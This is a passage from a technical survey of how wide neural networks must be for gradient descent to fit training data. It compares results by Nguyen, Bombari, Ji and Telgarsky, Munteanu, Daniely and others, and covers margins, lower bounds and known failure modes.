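This bound requires neither nearly orthogonal inputs nor coupled initialisation. LeCun's scheme uses output weights of about 1/√m, whereas the standard network uses output weights of ±1 and a fixed factor of 1/√m. Both give initial outputs of order one, but without the fixed factor the gradients for the output weights are √m times larger. The kernel grows like m, as it does with an output multiplier of √m, but the initial output stays of order one. As with a large multiplier, the step size must shrink at least as fast as 1/m.

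In the running example, λ\* is smaller than λ0. For two inputs whose directions have inner product ρ, the average product of a ReLU unit's outputs expands as 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + …, and the terms beyond ρ² add about 0.011 to the diagonal. With λ\* at roughly 0.011, the bound is about 10¹⁰ units, compared with 10¹⁶ for Song and Yang's general bound and 10⁸ with coupled initialisation.

If gradient descent starts from specially chosen weights, n units in the last hidden layer are enough at any depth, and the other layers can have constant width. Nguyen sets the output weights to zero and multiplies all the hidden weights by a factor β. In a network with L weight matrices, τ² then grows like β^(2(L−1)), while the other side of each condition grows more slowly, so a large enough β satisfies them all. As before, larger initial weights make up for a narrower network. The required β depends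 on the data and can be far from any value used in practice.

For deep networks that start close to LeCun's initialisation, the condition on the last hidden layer is

m ≥ C n³ max(w, d)³, up to logarithms,

where w is the width of the other hidden layers. The output weights have to start with variance m^(−4/3), smaller than LeCun's 1/m. Nguyen calls this width cubic, which is accurate only if w and d grow very slowly with n. In the running example with w = 50, the bound is about 10¹⁴ units. It treats the depth as a constant.

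The proof relies entirely on the output layer. Training only the output weights is a convex problem, and gradient descent would reach zero loss if F had n linearly independent rows. Nguyen's theorem shows that gradient descent still reaches zero loss when the hidden layers are trained at the same time, but it doesn't show that training them helps. Like the proof by Song and colleagues, Nguyen's proof needs at least n units in the last hidden layer, because with fewer units F would have a singular value of zero.

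### A wide first layer

Practical networks are often widest near the input and narrower towards the output. Nguyen and Mondelli (2020) had already proved convergence for this shape in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*. In their setup, the first hidden layer has at least n units, and the widths never increase from the second layer on. The activation is smooth with a slope between some γ > 0 and 1, like a smoothed leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by γ.

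The proof uses the gradient for the weights just after the wide layer. Computing it requires backpropagating the residual through all the later weight matrices. Because the widths do not increase, each of these matrices can have a positive smallest singular value, so no direction of the residual is lost. The activations have positive slope, so they do not zero out the residual either, as a ReLU with slope zero could. The residual can still shrink at each layer, and the guaranteed convergence rate contains a factor (γ²/4)^L.

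A first layer of n units is again enough for specially chosen weights, with small weights just after the wide layer and large, well-conditioned ones in the layers beyond. With LeCun's initialisation the requirement is of order

n² · 2^(O(L))/λ\*²,

where λ\* now refers to the smooth activation. Nguyen and Mondelli prove that λ\* stays above a constant for random inputs if n is at most a fixed power of d. The proof never refers to an infinitely wide network, which is why the other layers can be narrow. If one layer keeps a constant width, the usual infinite-width tangent kernel does not even exist.

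### About √n units per layer

A network can have n parameters with far fewer than n units, because two neighbouring layers of w units have w² weights between them. In *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2023) prove that such a network can be large enough for its initial tangent kernel to have no small eigenvalue.

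They use the kernel term for the weights between the last two hidden layers. For each input, the gradient with respect to these weights contains the product of every output of the lower layer with every entry of the signal backpropagated to the upper layer. If both layers have w units, the gradient has w² entries, so up to w² such gradients can be linearly independent. With 32 units in each layer, the gradient has 1,024 entries, so the gradients for 1,000 examples could be linearly independent. Nguyen's matrix F has only one column per unit, so it needs 1,000 units for the same number of examples.

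Proving that the gradients are linearly independent is harder than counting them. For fixed weights, statistically independent inputs give independent gradients, but these share an average, which makes the standard tools for random matrices hard to apply. Bombari and colleagues subtract the average from each of the two vectors and then from their products, and show that this changes the kernel by less than its smallest eigenvalue. Their bound on that eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of weights between the two layers. In simulations of networks with two hidden layers as wide as the input, the smallest eigenvalue grew as predicted.

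The theorem requires the number of weights between the last two hidden layers to be much larger than n log⁸n. The logarithmic factor is large at realistic sizes. For n = 1,000 it is about five million, so the two layers would need about 72,000 units each just to match n log⁸n.

The theorem also assumes a smooth activation, one output and independent random inputs from a distribution without heavy tails, such as a Gaussian. Each layer may be at most a constant factor wider than the one before, starting from the input. The widths therefore cannot exceed order d, and n cannot exceed order d². The running example, with d² = 2,500, meets this limit on n, as do MNIST and CIFAR10.

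The eigenvalue bound holds for common initialisations, including LeCun's, but the convergence theorem of Bombari and colleagues requires a specially chosen one. With so few units, width alone cannot keep the kernel from changing during training. Chizat and colleagues' result on lazy training shows that the scale of the output can prevent this change at any width, provided the initial kernel has no zero eigenvalue.

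The table lists the bounds for deep networks with one output, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column also omits the depth factors and treats all eigenvalues as constants, so it mainly shows how the bounds depend on n. Smooth activations often have small eigenvalues, so their actual requirement can be much larger than the column shows.

| Result | Layers that must be wide | Required width | Activation | Running example, effect of n |
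|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | all | n²⁴L¹²/s⁸ | ReLU | 10⁷² |
| Zou and Gu | all | n⁸L¹²/s⁴ | ReLU | 10²⁴ |
| Du, Lee and colleagues, fully connected | all | 2^(O(L)) n⁴/λ_L⁴ | smooth | 10¹² |
| Du, Lee and colleagues, residual | all | n⁴L² | smooth | 10¹² |
| Nguyen, near LeCun's initialisation | last | n³ max(w, d)³ | ReLU | 10¹⁴ with w = d = 50 |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, LeCun's initialisation | first | 2^(O(L)) n²/λ\*² | smooth | 10⁶ |
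| Nguyen, special initial weights | last | n | ReLU | 10³ |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, special initial weights | first | n | smooth | 10³ |
| Bombari and colleagues, special initial weights | none wider than about √n | √n | smooth | 32 |

### A Transformer whose width grows like log n

A Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes as input a sequence of vectors called tokens. Its attention heads compute weighted averages of the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) study a network with one layer of m heads. Each head passes its average through a single hidden unit with a bounded, smooth activation such as tanh, and the network sums the results and scales the sum by the usual factor 1/√m.

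The initialisation is coupled, so the network starts at zero. Training uses projected gradient descent: whenever the weights of a head move further than a set distance of order 1/√m from their start, the algorithm moves them back to that distance. This keeps training in the lazy regime by force. After t steps, the average of the weights over all steps has a mean squared error of at most order

D²/√t + √(D log(n/δ)/m) + √(D³/m),

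where D is the token dimension d plus a logarithmic term. The first term comes from stopping after finitely many steps. The second measures how well m random heads can represent the targets, and the third how far the network is from its linearisation. Only the second contains n, so a mean squared error of ε requires a width of order ε⁻² log n if d is treated as a constant. The length of the sequence does not appear at all, because attention only averages tokens and its gradients stay bounded however many there are.

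The logarithmic dependence on n is possible because the theorem restricts the targets to functions that an infinitely wide linearised network can represent with a bounded shift of each head's weights. Applying the same shifts to m random heads gives an average of m independent terms. At any one input, this average is within about 1/√m of the target, and extending the guarantee to all n inputs increases this error bound by a factor of only √(log n). The proof does not need a positive definite kernel. Fitting arbitrary labels might require much larger shifts, and the constants in the bound grow with the size of the shifts.

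Arda and colleagues compare this with a 2023 theorem by Wu and colleagues for a shallow Transformer, which requires a width of order n². They say the theorem guarantees convergence to zero loss at a linear rate, and that its proof, like Nguyen's, uses the smallest singular value of the last hidden layer's outputs. But the theorem requires the token dimension to be at least n, so it would not cover 1,000 examples with 50-dimensional tokens.

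The new theorem does not guarantee zero loss at any fixed width, because its last two terms remain however long training runs. Reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps. Even with a mean squared error of ε, a single example can be wrong by √(nε). Guaranteeing that every example is within 0.1 of its target therefore requires ε = 0.01/n, and a width of order n² log n. For a fixed mean error, the dimension can still make the required width large. With d = 50 and ε = 0.01, the third term alone requires more than 10⁹ heads, ignoring constants.

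Arda and colleagues trained networks with 8 to 256 heads on 5,000 sequences, with targets from the class the theorem covers. The lowest training loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m, as the bound predicts.

### One block wider than nd, without lazy training

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* covers Transformers with many layers and does not require the weights to stay near their initial values. Fitting n examples with d output coordinates each imposes nd conditions. One feedforward block near the output with more than nd hidden units is enough, and the other layers can be narrow. In the running example, nd is 50,000 if the outputs also have 50 coordinates. According to the paper, this width may be more than necessary.

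The purpose of the width, unlike in the lazy proofs, is to ensure that the Jacobian has nd linearly independent rows for almost every choice of weights and inputs. The activations must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, which is true of tanh and GELU but not ReLU. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero. It is therefore enough to find, for almost all weights, one set of inputs that makes the rows independent, because they are then independent for almost all inputs.

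At almost every starting point, gradient descent then meets only weights at which the kernel's smallest eigenvalue μ is positive. The loss, averaged over the examples, satisfies

‖gradient‖² ≥ (2μ/n) · loss.

In the lazy proofs, the width keeps the corresponding eigenvalue above λ0/2 throughout training, which gives a linear rate. Here nothing prevents μ from shrinking towards zero as the weights move, so the decay can slow and stop before the loss reaches zero. The theorem guarantees only that the gradient's length falls to a chosen tolerance ε. By the inequality, the loss is then at most nε²/(2μ), which can be large if μ is tiny. A smaller ε can also mean that the proof has to cover a larger region of weights and that gradient descent has to take smaller steps.

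In return, the allowed step size need not shrink as the largest width grows. With commonly used initial weights and some further assumptions about the architecture, it depends on the depth and the smaller dimension of each weight matrix.

The statement about the loss landscape follows from the same rank condition. At a stationary point the gradient Jᵀr is zero, where J is the Jacobian and r the residual. If the rows of J are independent, r must also be zero, so the network fits every example. This argument fails only for weights where the rows are dependent. Those weights form a set of volume zero, but gradient descent that starts outside the set can still approach a stationary point inside it.

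## Classification needs far less width when the classes are well separated

With squared loss, a network has to match n target values, and the width theorems cover every possible choice of those values. A classifier has an easier task. If each label y_i is +1 or −1, the output f(x_i) only has to have the same sign as y_i. The usual training loss for this task is the logistic loss,

R = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−y_i f(x_i))).

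An example's loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when the network's output is zero. The loss is higher when the output has the wrong sign, and it shrinks as the output grows in the right direction. No finite weights make the loss exactly zero, so the theorems give the number of steps needed to bring it below a chosen ε. Once R is below 0.69/n, the network classifies every training example correctly.

With logistic loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to f(x_i) is −y_i p_i/n, where p_i = 1/(1 + e^(y_i f(x_i))) lies between 0 and 1. Gradient descent therefore always pushes the output on example i towards its label, so the vector of n pushes stays in one of the 2ⁿ orthants of n-dimensional space. With squared loss, an output can overshoot its target, so each push can have either sign and the vector can point in any direction. The kernel must then have no small eigenvalue. Nitanda, Chinot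 and Suzuki (2019), in *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems*, pointed out that with logistic loss the kernel only has to be positive on that orthant, and replaced the condition on λ0 with a weaker one about separating the two classes.

### The kernel margin

Let v be a rule that assigns to every possible initial weight vector w a vector v(w) of length at most 1. For the ReLU network, the kernel margin γ is the largest number for which some rule v satisfies

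y_i · E[ v(w)·x_i · 1(w·x_i > 0) ] ≥ γ for every example i,

where E is the average over standard normal w, and 1(w·x_i > 0) is 1 if the unit is active on x_i and 0 otherwise. The rule describes how to move each unit, with the direction reversed for units whose output sign is −1. The margin is the resulting gain, in the direction of the label, for the example that gains least. A random unit is active on a given input half the time, so γ is at most ½.

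For two inputs of length one at an angle θ, γ can be worked out by hand. Suppose their labels are opposite. A random unit is active on the first input alone with probability θ/(2π), and on the second alone with the same probability. Such a unit can move directly along or against its input, for a gain of 1. With probability (π − θ)/(2π) a unit is active on both inputs, and has to raise one output while lowering the other. Its best direction is along the difference between the inputs, which gains sin(θ/2) for each. Therefore

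γ = θ/(2π) + sin(θ/2) · (π − θ)/(2π).

If the labels are equal, the best direction for the shared units is halfway between the inputs, and cos(θ/2) replaces sin(θ/2). An averaging bound by Munteanu and colleagues shows that no other rule does better.

| Angle between the inputs | Smallest kernel eigenvalue | γ, opposite labels | γ, equal labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 60° | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.455 |
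| 10° | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.498 |
| 1° | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.500 |

Two nearby inputs always make the eigenvalue small, but they make γ small only if their labels differ. A single pair of inputs with opposite labels at distance b limits γ to b/2, however well separated the rest of the data are, so one mislabelled near-duplicate can make the margin small.

Adding examples does not necessarily reduce γ. If a plane through the origin separates the classes and no input is closer to it than γ0, moving every unit in the direction perpendicular to the plane gives γ ≥ γ0/2 for any n. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, also give a data set whose classes no plane can separate. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates are (c, 0) or (−c, 0) and −1 if they are (0, c) or (0, −c). The other d − 2 coordinates are ±c and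 do not affect the label. This data set has n = 2^d points, but γ is at least 1/(60d), so 1/γ grows no faster than log n.

### Why the width depends on log n

Ji and Telgarsky analyse the same two-layer ReLU network as Du and colleagues. Their proof compares the weights W(t) after t steps with a reference point

W\* = W(0) + D·U,

where U shifts each unit k by a_k v(w_k(0))/√m. The length of U over all units together is at most 1, so W\* is within a distance D of the start.

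To first order, moving the weights by U raises y_i f(x_i) by an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1, whose mean is at least γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ this gain is at least

γ − √(2 log(n/δ)/m)

for all n examples at once. The proof needs n averages to be accurate, and n enters only through a logarithm. With squared loss, Du and colleagues had to control an n-by-n matrix in spectral norm, which added a factor of n².

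The distance D must be large enough to overcome the random initial outputs, which are at most √(2 log(4n/δ)) in size, and still leave every example confidently on the right side. Ji and Telgarsky choose

D = (4/γ) · (√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε)).

If few units switch, the linearised network then has a loss of at most ε/4 at W\*.

They next follow the distance between the weights and W\*. For a step size η of at most 1,

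‖W(t+1) − W\*‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W\*‖² − ηR(W(t)) + 2ηR_t(W\*),

where R_t is the loss of the network linearised at W(t). This inequality uses the convexity of the logistic loss and a special property of ReLU: the network's output equals the inner product of its weights and its gradient. While R_t(W\*) is at most ε/4, any step taken at a loss above ε/2 brings the weights closer to W\*. The squared distance starts at no more than D², so over T = 2D²/(ηε) steps the average loss is at most ε. Convergence is slower than with squared loss, since the number of steps grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε).

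It remains to limit how many units switch. In one step a unit moves by at most ηp/√m, where p is the average of the p_i. The same step moves the whole set of weights by at least ¾γηp in the direction of U. But the weights cannot travel further than (1 + √2)D in that direction, because they would then be too far beyond W\*. So the sum of ηp over all steps is at most 4D/γ, and each unit moves by at most

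4D/(γ√m).

This bound depends on ε only through the logarithm in D, even though the number of steps grows like 1/ε. Nitanda and colleagues had bounded the same sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which adds a factor of √T. For smooth activations, their main theorem therefore requires a width of order 1/(γ²ε) to misclassify at most a fraction ε of the examples. Classifying all n examples correctly requires ε below 1/n, so the width is again proportional to n.

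As in the proof for squared loss, the units that can switch for x_i start with |w_k(0)·x_i| below this distance, and their share is about equal to it. Switching therefore changes the contribution of the initial weights to the linearised output by at most about √m times the distance squared, or 16D²/(γ²√m). Keeping this below γD/4, so that it uses up only part of the gain from U, requires

m ≥ 4096 D²/γ⁶.

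Because D is of order 1/γ, the width is of order (log(n/δ) + log²(1/ε))/γ⁸. A first-exit argument, like the one for squared loss, shows that the bounds on movement and switching both hold throughout the T steps.

Suppose the running example has γ = 0.1, as it does if a plane through the origin separates the classes with a distance of 0.2 on each side. Then 1/γ⁸ is 10⁸. Including the constants and setting ε = δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 8 × 10¹⁴ units.

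### From 1/γ⁸ to 1/γ²

Munteanu and colleagues remove most of this requirement with two changes to the initial weights. Coupled initialisation makes the network start at zero, so D no longer has to overcome random outputs. They also multiply the initial weights by a factor β so large that, with high probability, no unit switches during training. The only condition left on the width then comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

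m ≥ 16 log(2n/δ)/γ².

With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 20,000 units for 1,000 examples and 31,000 for a million, so a network can have far fewer hidden units than examples. The width does not depend on ε.

The drawback is that β must be very large, of order n√m/(γ²εδ) up to logarithms in the formal theorem. For the 1,000 examples with ε = 0.01, the initial weights must be about 3 × 10¹³ times larger than usual. A single step moves a weight vector by at most 1/√m, or 0.007, so even 64-bit arithmetic would round most of these updates away.

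Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, require a width of order g⁴, where g is the distance from the initial weights to weights with a training error of 1/T. The construction of W\* suggests that g is of order log(T)/γ, which would make the required width of order 1/γ⁴, up to logarithms. Their analysis relies on smooth activations.

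*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for ReLU networks with L hidden layers, a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸ is enough for the training loss to fall like 1/T, again up to logarithms. Here γ is the margin that the gradients of all layers achieve at initialisation. An earlier theorem by Chen and colleagues required L²²/γ⁸. With ten hidden layers and γ = 0.1, the required width falls from 10³⁰ to 10²⁴ units per layer. The 2025 paper also lists a width of 1/γ⁸ for the two-layer ReLU analysis in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

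### How much width a small margin forces

Munteanu and colleagues obtain their lower bounds from n equally spaced points on a circle with alternating labels, for which γ is of order 1/n. The network's output is piecewise linear along the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| = 1, where the points keep their order and labels. Its slope can change at most 2m + 4 times, at the four corners and at the two places where each unit switches. Three neighbouring points with alternating labels need at least one change of slope between them, and there are n/3 separate groups of three. A network that classifies every point correctly therefore needs at least about n/6 units, which is of order 1/γ. This bound holds for any training method and any loss.

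Proofs based on the tangent kernel need slightly more width. They require the gradients at the initial weights to be linearly separable by class. If no unit switches between four neighbouring points on the circle, the linearised network is a linear function on all four, and no linear function has alternating signs there. Some unit must therefore switch inside each of the n/4 groups of four. A random unit switches inside a given group with probability 6/n, so hitting every group is the coupon collector's problem, which takes order n log n random units. These proofs therefore need a width of order (log n)/γ. Ji and Telgarsky had earlier shown that such proofs need a width of at least order 1/√γ.

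The gap between (log n)/γ and (log n)/γ² comes from the choice of U. On the circle, the terms in the average have mean γ but constant spread, so it takes about 1/γ² terms for the average to reliably have the right sign. In two dimensions, Munteanu and colleagues close the gap by adjusting the shifts to the number of units that fall in each sector. The number of sectors grows like (1/γ)^(d−1), so this adjustment gives no improvement in three or more dimensions.

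### Random labels bring back a power of n

Averaging the definition of γ over all the examples gives, for any labels,

γ² ≤ yᵀHy/n²,

where y is the vector of labels and H the infinite-width kernel. If the labels are random, the off-diagonal terms of yᵀHy cancel on average and the diagonal contributes n/2. The right-hand side is then 1/(2n) on average, and by Markov's inequality γ is at most √(5/n) with probability 0.9. (Ji and Telgarsky state the smaller bound 1/√(20n), but the constant cannot be right. Munteanu and colleagues show that d orthogonal inputs together with their opposites have γ = 1/√(2n) for every labelling.)

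The table compares the requirements for a margin of 0.1 with those for γ = 1/√(2n), a typical upper limit for random labels. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Result | Width | Running example, γ = 0.1 | Running example, random labels | Growth with n for random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | 1/γ⁸ | 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹³ | n⁴ |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis, smooth activation | 1/γ⁴ | 10⁴ | 4 × 10⁶ | n² |
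| Munteanu and colleagues | 1/γ² | 100 | 2,000 | n |

The margin may also be much smaller than 1/√(2n). For arbitrary labels, λ0 guarantees only that γ ≥ λ0/n. Nitanda and colleagues prove this bound for smooth activations with slope at most 1, and the same argument gives it for ReLU. At γ = λ0/n, the width 1/γ² becomes n²/λ0², the same as the coupled bound for squared loss. The saving from logistic loss therefore depends on how well the labels fit the geometry of the inputs.

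Munteanu and colleagues conjecture that n random points with random labels still have a margin γ of order 1/√n when the number of dimensions is proportional to log n. If they are right, no training method can avoid the exponent 2 in the 1/γ² width requirement. In so few dimensions, a network with m units can store only about m bits, up to logarithmic factors, and it would have to store about n = 1/γ² random labels.

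## The least width that could suffice, and the width that suffices in experiments

The argument about storing random labels applies to any training method, and it has a simple version for exact targets. In the two-layer network, the n predictions are a function of the md hidden weights. If md is smaller than n, the predictions the network can produce have zero volume in n-dimensional space, so almost every choice of targets has no exact fit. Training the output weights as well does not help, because doubling a_k has the same effect in a ReLU network as doubling w_k. The network therefore needs at least n/d units, which is 20 in the running example.

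Matching only the signs of the labels takes nearly as many parameters as fitting their exact values. Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, notes that a network needs about n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to classify even slightly more than half of n arbitrarily labelled examples correctly.

About n/d units are also enough for an exact fit to exist if the inputs are in general position, meaning here that any d of them are linearly independent. Take d − 1 of the inputs and a vector u perpendicular to all of them. No other input is perpendicular to u. Choose v so that v·x_i equals the target y_i on the chosen inputs, and z so that z·x_i equals 1 on them. Now combine four units:

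[σ((u + εz + ε²v)·x) − σ((u + εz)·x) − σ((u − εz + ε²v)·x) + σ((u − εz)·x)] / ε².

If ε is small enough, only the first two units are active on the chosen inputs, and the expression equals y_i. On every other input the four units are all active or all inactive, and their outputs cancel. Four units can therefore fit d − 1 targets without changing the network's output on the other inputs. In the running example, 21 such groups fit all 1,000 inputs with 84 units. Dividing by ε² makes the weights very large, so the construction is little evidence of what gradient descent can find.

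### Inputs on or near a line

Some inputs need far more than n/d units. Suppose all inputs lie on a line p + tq that misses the origin. Munteanu and colleagues' argument for points on a circle also applies here. Each unit switches at most once along the line, so the output is piecewise linear with at most m kinks. Welper (2026) uses the same fact, that one-dimensional ReLU networks of width m are linear splines with m freely placed knots, in *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*.

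If the targets of n inputs on a line alternate between +1 and −1, the slope of the network's output must change sign at least n − 2 times. This requires at least 998 units for 1,000 inputs, even if the network only has to get the signs of the targets right. This lower bound is nearly exact, because n units can always fit n distinct inputs.

The count of n/d fails here because each unit has 50 weights, but on the line they affect its output only through the two numbers w·p and w·q. The inputs are also not in general position, since any three of them are linearly dependent.

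Moving the inputs off the line by tiny random amounts puts them in general position, and 84 units are again enough in principle, but the weights must be very large. Suppose every input is within 10⁻⁶ of the line. A network with 84 units cannot have the right sign at all 1,000 nearby points on the line, so at one of them its output differs from the target by at least 1. To fit the corresponding input, the output must change by at least 1 over a distance of at most 10⁻⁶. Its slope is at most √84 times the average length of the weight vectors, so that average must be at least 10⁶/√84, or about 109,000, whereas the vectors start with a length of about 7. The number of units needed therefore depends on how large the weights may become.

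Such data also have a very small λ0. If we scale the 1,000 inputs to length one, their directions span less than 180 degrees, so two of them are within 0.18 degrees of each other. By the two-input calculation, λ0 is then at most about 0.0005, and the coupled bound n²/λ0² rises from 10⁸ to at least 4 × 10¹² units.

### Random inputs with random labels

For random inputs, training can succeed with close to n/d units. Daniely draws n points independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, where n = d^c for a fixed c > 1, and gives each a random label of +1 or −1. The network has coupled initialisation and large output weights of ±B, and stochastic gradient descent minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). The trained network memorises all but a fraction ε of the examples, with probability approaching one as n grows, if its width is of order n/d and it trains for order n/ε² steps, both up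 to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers ReLU and most other common activations.

"Memorises" means only that the output has the same sign as the label. With ε = 0.01, the output may have the wrong sign on ten of the 1,000 examples in the running example, and the loss need not be close to zero. The required width does not depend on ε, so setting ε just below 1/n gives the correct sign on every example without a wider network, but training then takes about n³ steps, or 10⁹ in the running example, ignoring logarithmic factors.

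The large output weights, like a large output multiplier κ, keep training lazy at any width. The remaining question is how many random units the linearised network needs. Fitting random labels requires a function whose squared norm under the infinite-width kernel is of order n. If we replace the infinite network with m random units, the mean squared error is at most of order n/m for general inputs. The error falls to order n/(md) when the inputs spread evenly over all directions, because each unit contributes a vector of d weights whose inner product with a typical input is only about 1/√d times the vector's length.

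If the error only has to be below a constant, the argument gives md of order n. For a small error ε, this argument alone would require n/ε² parameters, and therefore n³ to memorise every example, since that takes ε of about 1/n. Daniely removes the 1/ε² dependence with a finer analysis of random inputs. For the squared loss, he cites a result by Fiat and colleagues that training the linearised ReLU network can memorise n points with about n parameters.

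For random labels, Munteanu and colleagues' bound is of order n units. This is d times larger than the other result because it uses only the kernel margin and not the spread of the inputs. The two results agree up to logarithms when d is of order log n, as in their conjecture.

Daniely (2020), in *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks*, replaces the large output weights with a standard orthogonal initialisation and proves that a single gradient step can memorise every label in a set of about md/log⁴d randomly labelled Gaussian inputs. The step moves each example's output towards its label by order log d, while the other examples together disturb it by only about √(log d). The disturbance stays this small only if the activation's slope averages zero over Gaussian inputs, which is true of the absolute value but not of ReLU, whose slope averages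 ½. The theorem also needs at least log⁴d units, and orthogonal initialisation allows at most d. With constants set to one, both conditions can hold only above roughly 5,500 dimensions, so the theorem does not cover the running example.

### About log n units in very high dimensions

When d exceeds n, a single unit has more parameters than there are examples, so the lower limit on width comes from which units are active. With orthogonal inputs, the network can fit example i only if some unit starts out active on x_i with an output sign that matches the target. A random unit meets this condition with probability ¼, so the probability that none of m units meets it is (¾)^m. Covering all n examples therefore takes on the order of log n units.

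*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that 4 log(n/δ) units are enough for gradient flow to reach zero training loss if the inputs are nearly orthogonal. For 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, this is 47 units. Both layers train, and the initial weights can have any scale, so the result does not depend on lazy training. The proof shows that the loss keeps falling while every example has an active unit, and that the most active unit with the right sign stays active. The second step requires each output weight to start at least as large as the length of its unit's weight vector, which PyTorch's default initialisation does not provide.

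The condition requires the inputs to be nearly orthogonal. If the inputs have unit length and the targets are equal in size, the matrix of inner products between different inputs must have a spectral norm below 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 examples. For 1,000 random inputs in 50 dimensions, the norm is about 29, and random inputs meet the condition only when the dimension is of order n², about a million. Dana and colleagues explain that when inputs are correlated, the units may all turn early in training towards one direction that suits the data on average, and the network can then no longer fit the individual examples.

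### Where gradient descent fails

Safran and Shamir measured how often gradient descent gets stuck at local minima when it trains narrow networks. Their target is a sum of k ReLU units with orthogonal weight vectors of length one. The trained network is also a sum of ReLU units, with every output weight fixed at +1. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero. When a run ended with a loss above zero, they checked by computer that the loss curves upwards in every direction strongly enough to guarantee a local minimum within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the final point. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that ended near such a minimum.

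| Units in the target | Same number of trained units | One extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

One extra unit helps less and less as the networks grow. These numbers do not give the width needed for n examples, because the loss is averaged over all Gaussian inputs, which corresponds to an infinite training set, and because "extra" means more units than the target has.

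Other failures can happen at any width. In *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) study fully connected networks with biases, Gaussian initial weights and an activation that is constant on some interval, such as ReLU. They prove that, with positive probability, the expected loss stays above its lowest possible value at every step of training. This holds for plain stochastic gradient descent, Adam and many related methods, provided the best prediction is not the same for every input. The expected loss may be an average over a finite training set, so the theorem also covers the training loss.

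The cause is inactive units. If every unit in a layer is inactive on all inputs, the output is constant and the gradients that could reactivate the units are zero. Do and colleagues give no probability for this, but with one hidden layer of m units it is at most 2^(−m), or about one in a million for 20 units. The width theorems do not conflict with this result, because their failure probability δ allows for such initialisations.

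Depth makes such failures more likely. A later layer receives no negative inputs because the ReLU units before it never output negative values, so if all its weights and biases start out negative, its own ReLU units output zero. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* uses this event in its bound.

That paper (2024) considers layers of at most l units, each layer with up to l(l + 1) weights and biases. If each weight and bias is negative with probability ½, a layer starts inactive with probability at least 2^(−l(l+1)). For l = 2 this is 1 in 64, and a network with 200 such layers has at least one inactive layer about 96% of the time. For l = 20 the probability is about 10⁻¹²⁶ per layer, so depth alone would not cause this failure in any real network. The paper's bound also adds the probability that zero loss is attainable, so it gives no information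 about networks that can fit their data exactly.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) proves, under suitable assumptions, that a shallow ReLU network can reach its lowest possible loss only if none of its units is inactive. A wider network is more likely to contain an inactive unit, and therefore more likely to miss that loss. But this requirement makes sense only when every additional active unit would lower the best possible loss. If a network has more units than it needs, the active ones can fit the data without the inactive one.

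Networks with polynomial activations can also fail because of the signs of their output weights. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) shows that, for activations of even degree, output weights that start positive and large enough relative to the hidden weights stay positive. The network's output then never becomes negative, so it cannot fit a negative target at any width. If the signs are random, wider networks are less likely to start with all output weights positive.

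This example conflicts with a much stronger claim in *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025), that gradient flow converges linearly to zero loss with probability one once the number of parameters reaches n times the number of outputs, for any network built from polynomials and piecewise nonzero polynomials. The network Σ a_k (w_k·x)², with one training example and the target −1, shows that the claim cannot hold in this generality. Under gradient flow, 2a_k² − ‖w_k‖² stays constant for each unit. With positive probability under Gaussian initialisation, this quantity and a_k both start positive for every unit. The output then never falls below zero, so the loss never falls below ½. The paper extends the claim to ReLU by approximating the activation, but the claim cannot hold with probability one for ReLU itself, because a whole layer can start out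 inactive.

### Experiments that vary the width

Despite these failures, networks in experiments do train close to the parameter limit. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's experiments, training began to succeed near md = n. If the pattern extends to the running example, success would begin at about 20 units, perhaps slightly more. They counted a run as successful if the length of the residual fell below 0.25% of the target vector's length within 15,000 steps. The boundary between failure and success followed the line md = n more closely with 200 examples than with 100.

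Oymak and Soltanolkotabi caution that the boundary may lie elsewhere for worst-case data. It does for inputs on a line, where a network with 20 units cannot fit alternating targets at all.

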